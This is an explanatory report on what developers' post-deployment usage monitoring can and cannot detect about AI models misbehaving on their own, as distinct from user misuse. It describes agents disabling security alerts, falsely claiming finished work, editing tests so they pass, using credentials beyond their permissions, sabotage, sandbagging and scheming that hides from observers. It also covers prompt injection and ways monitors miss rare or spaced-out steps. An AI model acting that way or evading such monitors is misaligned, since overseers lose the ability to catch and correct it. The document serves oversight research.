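# What post-deployment usage monitoring can detect about a model's own misalignment

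## What is usage monitoring, and what would a model's own misalignment look like in it?

Usage monitoring is a developer's automated and human review of the inputs, outputs and actions of an AI model in use. Companies that sell access to large models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run software over the traffic between customer and model and pass some of it to human reviewers. They may then warn, restrict or ban the account behind flagged traffic, which is called account enforcement. Monitoring usually targets misuse, in which a user seeks to do harm and gets the model to help. But a model can also do harm when its user asks for nothing wrong. This danger is generally called misalignment, which *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes as a model not doing what the people building it want. How much misalignment usage monitoring can reveal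 depends on what evidence the behavior leaves in the records and how rare the behavior is.

Usage monitoring examines records of what users asked and what the model did. It is part of a wider field whose vocabulary is still unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "post-deployment monitoring" for any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in working operation. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, it divides this monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Misuse comes under security, along with attacks from outside. No category is specific to a model that acts against its instructions. Such a model might fall under functionality, which covers whether a system still works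 as intended, and the paper does list identifying deceptive behavior among the open challenges.

### Testing, training and use

Before release, developers test a model in situations they choose. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes these tests as fixed sets of tasks with defined criteria, which let developers compare models on known failures. No test set covers every situation, and the same model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, as Rao and colleagues point out. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, though this doesn't necessarily make it behave better. OpenAI found that models that did a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what an evaluator wants) heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained somewhat useful for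 ranking models.

Monitoring training runs is separate from usage monitoring. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, OpenAI counts flags for misaligned behavior at each step and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. The tools resemble those of usage monitoring, but the model is still changing and the developer sets its tasks. Assurances about training therefore may not extend to deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the safeguards OpenAI proposed in September 2026 apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models by staff or customers.

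Internal deployment is use of a model by the developer's own staff, and external deployment is use by customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats them as successive stages after research, with a safety review before each stage. Internal use can begin months before release and can give the model more access. Employees may let a model reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account of the same policy. External deployment involves a far greater variety of people and tasks, and it limits what data the developer may keep. Under a zero data retention contract, for example, the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, so its staff cannot review them later.

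Evidence from a model's internal use only partly applies to customers' use, and vice versa. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports what the company's monitors find in internal traffic and covers customers' use of its Astra model separately. Internal use reflects the working habits of OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI cautions that findings from it may not hold elsewhere.

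### Four sources of a bad outcome

When a session with a model ends badly, the cause may be the user, a third party, an honest error, or the model's own initiative. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts risks in a similar way, by which actor, if any, has bad intent. It separates them because they need different remedies, and measures against a hostile person are of limited use against a hostile system.

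Misuse is the clearest case. A user asks a chatbot to write an email that looks like a bank's security notice so that he can collect passwords. He intends the harm and uses the model to cause it.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize her inbox, and one message has an instruction in white text on a white background for any AI reading it to forward her recent invoices to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, it is carrying out a plan made by the third party, not by the user or the model.

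*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations, gives an everyday example of an honest error, which involves no adversary. A user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. Without asking which the user meant, the assistant wrote code that removed whole rows, and the user lost the data.

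Model-initiated misbehavior is conduct by the model that neither its user nor its developer asked for or authorized. Suppose an office worker asks a model to add a meeting to everyone's calendar. The model has no access to one colleague's calendar, so it logs in as her with a password it came across in an old note and adds the meeting. The request was harmless, but nobody had authorized the login.

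Some cases are harder to classify than these examples. An honest error also produces something nobody wanted, but the model was attempting the task it was given and got it wrong. Shah and colleagues define a misaligned system as one that causes harm knowingly, though they count a bias that training has made instinctive as "knowing". Logs don't record whether a model knew it was causing harm. In a case OpenAI has disclosed, one of its agents switched off security alerts because it had read "send no Slack messages" as applying to them, and one could argue for calling this either an error or misalignment. Sheahan uses "misalignment" broadly enough to include the spreadsheet macro, which she rates a minor violation of OpenAI's rules for model behavior. Any count of misalignments therefore depends heavily on the definition used by whoever is counting. An incident can also have more than one source.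 Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control.

These differences determine what a monitor has to look for. A misuse monitor uses categories that describe harmful requests, harmful content or abusive accounts, whereas a misalignment monitor compares what the model did with what its instructions and permissions allowed. In the calendar case, a misuse monitor would find only an innocent request from a customer in good standing. Detecting the problem would require comparing the login with the permissions. Shah and colleagues propose monitoring for both dangers. Their misuse monitoring should detect a person trying to get at dangerous capabilities, while their misalignment monitoring treats the model itself as an untrusted insider, an idea borrowed from computer security.

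### What each kind of misbehavior leaves in a log

A log of an ordinary chat holds the user's messages and the model's replies. An agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. Its log can hold a whole trajectory, which is the full ordered record of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results in one task. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. Some developers also use activation probes, small classifiers that analyze a model's internal numerical state instead of its text. Model-initiated misbehavior comes in several kinds, which differ in how much evidence they leave for any of these methods to find.

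A false claim of finished work is the easiest kind of misalignment to detect, because the evidence tends to be in the record itself. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) lists such claims among the most common failures of the company's models then in use. In one of Sheahan's cases, the assistant kept promising to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it could not do the work. The record showed both the contradiction and the user's growing annoyance. With an agent, the check can be even more direct, since a report that "all tests pass" is clearly false if the trajectory contains no test run.

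Cheating on a task, or "reward hacking", is somewhat harder to detect. For example, an agent asked to repair a program that fails a test might edit the test so that it always passes. The edit is in the log, but the session looks like a success unless the monitor knows what the task was for. The agent's chain of thought can help a good deal. OpenAI describes a model that writes out its intention to cheat as more "monitorable" than one that does not.

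An agent that exceeds its permissions usually leaves evidence in its tool calls, such as a file opened, a credential used, or a command sent to somebody else's machine. But the same command may be allowed for one user and forbidden for another, and the instruction forbidding it may have come hours earlier in the session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that in long tasks, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A monitor has to read the whole trajectory to catch this, because it will miss the problem if it judges actions one at a time.

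Covert sabotage and deliberate underperformance are much harder to detect, because the log may record the damage without any sign of intent. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how a model that helps with research could fudge figures, hide an unwelcome result or steer its users towards dead ends. A wrong figure looks the same in the log whether it came from sabotage or an honest error. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to redo the work, find a pattern over many sessions, or catch the model explaining itself in its chain of thought. Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is even harder to show, because the log records only what the model did, not what it could have done. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested for a related behavior, deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters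 to a task, and found it in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those were controlled tests on 2025 models, where the researchers had built the situation and knew what the model knew, which is seldom possible when monitoring live traffic.

The last kind is hidden misalignment, a disposition to act against the developer's or user's intent that the model conceals when it expects to be observed. OpenAI calls this "scheming" and compares it to a stock trader breaking the law and covering his tracks so well that he looks honest and unusually successful from outside. A model that waits for an opportunity is harder to catch than the trader because it hasn't done anything wrong yet, and its log may contain only good work until the opportunity arrives. Its chain of thought or a probe might reveal the misalignment, but neither is certain to.

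There is some evidence that a model's belief about being observed can change its behavior. In the same study, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the models' reasoning. Covert behavior rose when they removed thoughts about being in a test and fell when they added such thoughts. The experiment concerned tests, so it leaves open whether knowing about a monitor in ordinary use has the same effect. It also did not show that any released model was waiting for a chance to misbehave. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming, and called this a risk for the future.

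### Rare events and false alarms

Even when misbehavior leaves a trace, a monitor has to find it among a very large number of harmless sessions. Recall is the share of real cases of misbehavior that a monitor flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. The base rate is how common real cases are in the traffic.

Suppose that a developer handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 contain model-initiated misbehavior, and that the monitor has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless sessions. It flags 90 of the 100 bad sessions and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Reviewers therefore face 10,089 flags, of which 90 are real, and precision is about 0.9%. They must read roughly 112 flagged sessions for each true case. In general:

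precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With recall held at 90%, the result moves a great deal with the other two quantities:

| Bad sessions per million | False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
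| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 500,000 | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |

The bottom row shows a mixture that a laboratory test might use, half good and half bad. A monitor that looks nearly perfect on that mixture would overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms in live traffic. Test sets commonly contain a larger share of bad cases than real use does. Sheahan built hers in part from production conversations and raised the share of problematic behavior above its natural level. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but it gives a poor estimate of how many of their alarms would be real.

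One way around the problem is to fix the false-alarm rate first and then measure recall, as *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) does. The monitor gives each conversation x a score S(x), with higher scores for more suspicious conversations. The researchers choose a threshold t so that only a small share α of safe conversations, of a kind familiar from training, score above it (P(S(x) > t) = α). Recall is P(S(x) > t) over a set of bad conversations. Neither figure depends on the base rate. But α is set using familiar conversations, so harmless but unusual traffic may set off more alarms than the test suggests.

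Developers can also run a cheap, oversensitive screen before a slower, more careful one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a design that allows some false alarms from activation probes so that they miss less. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, to check what they missed. Such random checks are useful, but they can also miss rare events. In the example above, 10 bad sessions are among the 989,911 that the monitor did not flag. A 5% sample of those would contain about 49,500 sessions and, on average, 0.5 bad sessions.

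The example also assumes the developer knows there were 100 bad sessions. In live traffic the number of misses is unknown, so developers can't calculate recall from the alerts. They estimate it using known cases, recorded or staged, and the estimate holds for misbehavior that resembles those cases.

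## How do developers monitor usage after release, and whose traffic do they see?

Developers monitor their customers' traffic mainly to find misuse, which they first have to define. At Anthropic, a Safeguards team designs the Usage Policy, which sets out how customers may and may not use Claude models. Monitors take their categories of misuse from rules like these. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that handles serious cases, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. In October 2025, OpenAI outlined a similar system that combines automated detection with published reports on enforcement.

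### From a request to a banned account

The first check runs while the customer is using the model. A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that sorts text into categories such as harmless code and malware. Developers run classifiers on the user's message, the model's reply, or both, and can block a request that scores too high. For images, they can also use a simpler method called hash-matching, in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. None of these checks requires a person to read anything. OpenAI also keeps an abuse monitoring log for ordinary accounts on its API, which many businesses use to connect their own software to its models. The log can contain prompts, responses, and the classifiers' results.

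Checking requests one at a time misses harm that a user spreads across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation alone could come from a student. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Developers therefore run a second round of automated analysis over stored requests, both within an account and across accounts that seem connected.

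Investigators still have far more text than they can read, so developers also use models to summarize it. In hierarchical summarization, a model condenses each interaction into a short summary, and a second pass over the summaries looks for patterns across the account. Suppose a customer asks for a hundred social media posts, one at a time. Each post is harmless on its own, but the summaries show that all of them express the same political opinion in the voices of different invented people.

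Anthropic introduced a broader tool, Clio, in December 2024. Claude first extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software then groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. Finally, Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse. Clio drops groups that are too small, to protect users' privacy. Anthropic's staff used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had looked like a violation.

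Unlike a classifier, Clio doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for, so it could find kinds of problems that the Usage Policy doesn't list, perhaps including odd behavior by the model. But the groups depend on which attributes Claude extracts. If these describe what users wanted, they will reveal little about what the model did. The minimum group size also makes rare behavior harder to detect.

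Human investigators get involved when automated systems flag something serious or when someone outside the company sends a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, describes an account holder in Bangui, in the Central African Republic, who used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. In another case, investigators connected about 70 supposedly independent news websites to a single account because the sites shared hosting.

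Investigators may need to read users' conversations, and developers restrict who can do this. For its most capable models, Anthropic blocks all staff from reading stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. The investigation also creates new records, such as a summary of what the account did.

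People may also read customers' conversations for reasons unrelated to misuse. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, relaying an investigation by 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors whom OpenAI hired to read anonymized excerpts from ChatGPT. They summarize what the user was trying to do and rate several possible replies from one to seven. These reviewers assess the model's behavior, and they read ordinary conversations that no misuse classifier would flag. However, most of the reported goals concern tone, such as using fewer emojis and flattering users less. A reviewer reading a chat excerpt would also struggle to notice that an agent has exceeded its permissions.

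Investigators next try to identify who is behind the activity, partly because a banned user can open another account. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organization so that it can act against all of them at once. The tracing is sometimes incomplete. Anthropic traced the 70 news websites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which clients had commissioned the articles.

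The usual penalty is a ban. Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Enforcement is harder when an attacker uses someone else's account. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model, to attack European political organizations for a month. The attacker's program rotated among the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. Banning those accounts would have cut off the customers whose keys were stolen.

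After a case, the developer uses what it has learned to improve its classifiers and warn others. Following the Bangui case, Anthropic built automated detections based on how the operation had behaved. In a fraud case involving fake dating apps, it sent findings to other AI companies because the operators had used those companies' models for some of the work. It also shares intelligence with authorities and victims. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that the company must by law report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps suspect images for manual review even when a customer's contract forbids it to keep anything else.

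### What the pipeline has found

Anthropic's September threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven harm areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation. Distillation here means secretly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

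Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba's distillation campaign. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers targeted about fifty organizations using "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many others. The group saved stolen passwords and target lists so that each session could continue from the last. A Russian espionage operation had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrite the malware until it went undetected.

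These cases show that monitoring can uncover complex operations, including some in which agents did most of the work. They don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel. They also reveal little about what the monitoring missed. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it points to the extra safeguards on them, which may well be the reason. But customers had Fable for only the last part of the period, and Anthropic would have reported the same result if it had missed an operation.

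Anthropic has also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking the cyber-related parts of its Usage Policy between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summaries, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This yielded 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI to write malware or other attack tools.

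Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from those it banned in that period, including only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so they are not a random sample of banned users. An attacker who left few traces was less likely to be included, and one who escaped detection could not be. The figures are therefore a guide to the methods of known attackers, but they do not measure the monitor's recall.

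None of the threat report's seven harm areas covers the model's own conduct. The study of banned accounts excludes it by design, because it includes only accounts whose holders Anthropic found to have broken the rules. Neither publication would cover the earlier example, in which a model logs in with somebody else's password to add a meeting to a colleague's calendar. The user asked for nothing wrong, so Anthropic would have no reason to ban the account.

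The threat report does describe some of Claude's behavior. For instance, Claude refused when the operator in Bangui asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The report also discusses at length how independently agents can work, but by this it means how much of an operation the attacker has delegated. In what Anthropic calls "vibe hacking", the attacker gives an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a range of targets, and lets it decide how. That goal is enough to justify a ban, whether or not the agent went further than the attacker intended.

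Other developers publish similar material. OpenAI lists threat intelligence reports among its safety measures, and Google published a tracker on hostile distillation earlier in 2026. Such reports help companies recognize the same attackers on their own services. They also give the public its most detailed view of what usage monitoring finds, but they cover what people do with models, not the models' own misalignment.

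### Which customers' records a developer can keep

A developer needs stored records to analyze behavior across sessions, and what it may store depends on the product and the contract. By default, OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs for API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Some functions are exceptions, such as audio transcription, for which OpenAI lists no retention.

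Businesses with confidential data can apply to OpenAI for stricter terms on data storage. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of its abuse logs, although some features may still store it for other purposes. Zero data retention does the same and also stops the main text functions from saving conversations. In return, customers are responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. Neither option is available for personal ChatGPT accounts.

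Under zero data retention, OpenAI's automated systems still evaluate each interaction, but they can't compare it with the previous week's. For agents, what OpenAI stores also depends on how the customer builds them. The company's dedicated agents function isn't eligible for zero data retention, so even under such a contract, OpenAI may store the data that the function saves to carry out its tasks until somebody deletes it. A customer can instead build an agent on the general-purpose Responses function, which is eligible. Two agents doing the same job could therefore leave very different records with OpenAI, although the stored task data is separate from the abuse logs.

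OpenAI can also withdraw the stricter terms from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under this provision, which OpenAI calls Safety Retention, it may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation and have people read it.

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes Fable, on every platform that offers them. The rule mainly affected organizations that had zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept data from its consumer plans. The data is deleted automatically after 30 days unless an automated flag or a legal duty requires Anthropic to keep it. Retention rules for other models did not change.

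Anthropic justified the rule by the need to detect attacks that span many requests. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to endanger its business, but called it essential. The argument for keeping some history is strong, since best-of-N jailbreaking is hard to recognize from one prompt, but the case for 30 days in particular is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic asked only for "a meaningful period of time" and did not argue for that number. The same article reports that many regulated companies accepted the security argument but still could not use the models, because they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material.

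### Monitoring that keeps the content from the developer

OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed systems that analyze behavior across requests without letting the developer's staff read them. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, 2026. The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI's automated systems process related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

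OpenAI can use this limited signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and may choose to send some of them to OpenAI, for instance to appeal. When OpenAI announced the system, a few early customers were testing it, and the company planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By November, its API documentation referred to the white paper and listed two versions of the system. In one, customers with zero data retention provide the storage. In the other, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs and excludes them from human review unless the law requires such review.

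Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes it as the result of work with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Customers can choose whether to store the data in their own cloud account, whether to manage the encryption keys, and whether to have fully automated review with no Anthropic staff involved.

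Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. For those customers, it temporarily gave up the analysis across requests that it had called essential weeks earlier. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the public beta opened on November 23.

In the beta, Anthropic moves prompts and outputs to the customer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. Automated systems then analyze a rolling window of recent traffic. When they detect a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case", which contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the relevant transcripts, but none of the conversation. The customer's security team uses the IDs to find and review the transcripts, then reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives data about the monitoring but can't see the prompts or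 responses.

The arrangement differs for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, where the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | What the developer's staff can see | Who reviews a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
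| Ordinary OpenAI API account | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Prompts and responses in the abuse logs | OpenAI |
| OpenAI zero data retention | OpenAI keeps none after processing | A limited signal from checks on each request | The customer, if it has kept its own records |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | Anthropic |
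| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Category and severity of an alert | The customer |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | In the customer's cloud account | Data about the monitoring, without conversations | The customer |

The newer systems move much of the work to the customer. Help Net Security observes that a regulated firm that adopts Anthropic's system now has to staff its own alert queue. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade article, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers OpenAI's design entirely workable because security teams have long relied on indirect indicators, but thinks verification is the hard part. A developer that sees only "cyber, severe" cannot tell whether the flag was right. It needs the customer's verdict to measure precision, and a busy or embarrassed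 customer may not provide one.

Letting customers do the review could help with model-initiated misbehavior. A bank's own security team knows what an employee asked an agent to do and which systems the agent was allowed to use, whereas an outside reviewer would have to guess. But each customer sees only its own cases. If the same model overstepped once at each of fifty companies, each might dismiss it as a one-off. The developer is best placed to notice the repetition and retrain the model, but it would have only alert categories and customer reports to work from.

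The length of Anthropic's rolling window also affects what the system can detect, but the company did not disclose it when it announced the system. An attacker could hide an operation by spacing out its steps so that no window contains enough of them to reveal it. An agent's misconduct could also go undetected if it developed slowly over a long project, even if the agent did not intend to hide it.

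### The claim that these systems can also catch agents

Anthropic presents Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a response to misbehaving models as well as malicious users. In its announcement, it warns of "autonomous misbehavior" and of agents that act destructively on their own. But the signals of serious misuse that it names are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. When the beta opened, Help Net Security reported the more specific claim that the monitoring could help identify agents that act beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software vulnerability to get into an internal database without permission.

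This is plausible for such a conspicuous case. An agent that breaks into a database issues much the same commands whether a criminal told it to or it chose the method itself, so a classifier for cyberattacks could flag them without any information about the user's intent. The customer's security team could then work out who was responsible. The calendar case would be harder to detect, because logging in with a valid password and adding a meeting doesn't look like an attack.

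Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Help Net Security's report on the beta gives a detection rate, a test result, or an example of an agent the system has caught in this way. Abdullahi writes that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated it during private testing, but reports no findings. The available evidence therefore shows that Anthropic intends the system to cover such agents, but not how well it does so.

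OpenAI similarly suggests that Private Safety Processing, by analyzing a whole task, should help catch an agent that continues to act after the user has told it to stop. The preview gives no results for such cases either, and OpenAI does not specify there whether these alerts would have their own category. If they shared one with ordinary misuse, OpenAI's staff could not tell from the alert whether the user or the agent was at fault. Other monitors that developers built specifically to check agents' conduct have a longer record.

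### What developers cannot see

Even with full logs, a developer sees only what passes through its own model. If an agent at a customer's company sends a command to another machine, the model's log will include the command and any result that comes back, but not necessarily what happened on that machine afterwards. Some agents also use tools run by other companies, and OpenAI notes that data sent to these tools is subject to those companies' retention policies. Similarly, Anthropic may see an influence operation being prepared, but must rely on public reporting and other outside research once the material is in circulation.

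When an operation uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of it, as with the fake dating apps. In a distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Zhipu, the main target was another US developer's model, while Claude mostly graded that model's answers. Anthropic's logs alone would have given a misleading idea of the campaign's purpose. An office agent that passes work between models from different developers would also leave records divided among those developers, even if everyone involved were honest.

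Resellers also complicate monitoring, because the account holder may not be the person using the model. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests over ten days, most of them to Claude Opus, and showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could see the text, but a customer who noticed strange behavior would have complained about Kimi. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude but sent buyers' requests to a different model, so any complaint from those buyers about "Claude" would have been about that other model.

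Developers cannot monitor privately run copies of open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the prompts or answers leaving their machines. The developer can monitor any online service it runs itself, but it has no logs to search or accounts to ban for private copies. If a private copy misbehaves without being instructed to, only the person or company running it is in a position to notice, and there will be a record only if they chose to keep one.

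## Why do monitors built for misuse tend to miss a model acting on its own?

A developer with complete logs can still miss a model's misbehavior if its monitors check those logs only for misuse. Developers also cite monitoring when they argue that their models are safe to release, so it matters whether each statement refers to monitoring for misuse or for misbehavior by the model itself.

### What developers claim for their monitoring

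OpenAI makes the broadest claim. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". The overview also announces separate misalignment monitoring for all customer use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI modeled this monitoring on the system for its own staff and accepted that it would take significant computing power. The company regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, which can help only against misbehavior that it detects. The overview gives no detection rate for customers' traffic.

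Given this announcement, it would be wrong to say that developers monitor customers' traffic only for misuse. The announcement also suggests that misuse monitoring is not enough to catch misaligned agents, since OpenAI would have had little reason to add a second system if its existing classifiers already caught them.

Anthropic's statements separate misuse from misalignment more clearly. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it assesses and responds to severe risks from its models, had until then come into force "primarily to address risks related to high-stakes human misuse". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also makes this distinction. The card cites expanded biological safeguards against misuse, along with cyber classifiers that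 have an extra margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. It refers to the company's August risk assessment for misalignment, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from "very low" before. In the system card for two other models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

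Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) expresses less confidence in the safeguards on customers' use of its models than in those on Anthropic's own use. It says catastrophic harm from misalignment is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. But it rates such harm as "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from internal use, and only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it comes from external use. The misalignment chapter's detailed appendix on usage monitoring covers internal use.

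Automated monitors review Anthropic staff's traffic after the fact, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week by hand, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company has since extended this review to most other internal use of agents. Monitoring of customers' use had a gap earlier in the year. Upstox, the news site of an Indian stockbroker, reported that, according to Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, external deployments had no monitoring specific to sabotage. This is a press summary of an older model's safeguards. Anthropic has since introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it hopes will catch misbehaving agents as well as malicious users.

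Outsiders have had little opportunity to check these claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Shah and colleagues' proposal at Google DeepMind to monitor for both dangers was a research plan and gives no assurance about a released product.

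| Claimed safeguard | Whose use it covers | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by GPT-6 Astra | Customers' | Misuse and misalignment |
| Misalignment monitoring whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools | Customers' | Misalignment |
| Biological and cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 | Customers' | Mainly misuse |
| 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for Anthropic's most capable models | Customers' | Misuse, including through hijacked accounts |
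| Automated and human review of Claude's work inside Anthropic | Staff's | Misalignment |

Sorted this way, the claims give much less assurance about misalignment in customers' use than a general statement like "we monitor our models after release" might suggest. OpenAI's system for Astra is the clear exception. For the others, the assurance depends on how far a safeguard against misuse also protects against a model acting on its own.

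### Five mismatches

Misuse monitoring differs from the monitoring needed to detect misalignment in its categories, its focus on accounts, its remedy, its records and its choice of suspect.

A misuse classifier's categories describe content, which can be harmless even when the agent's conduct is not, as in the calendar case. Suppose two agents issue the same command to delete a database. One is clearing test data at its user's request, while the other has been told to leave the database alone. A classifier that reads only the command must give both the same score, so no threshold would flag one and pass the other. To distinguish them, it would also need to see what each agent was authorized to do.

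Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four kinds of failure by agents in high-stakes simulations: covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabeling transcripts to influence what happened later, and coaching whistleblowers. Only the help with fraud clearly fits a usual misuse category, because a user wanted something harmful. A covert code change need not look like malware, and a false label on a transcript may be a single ordinary word.

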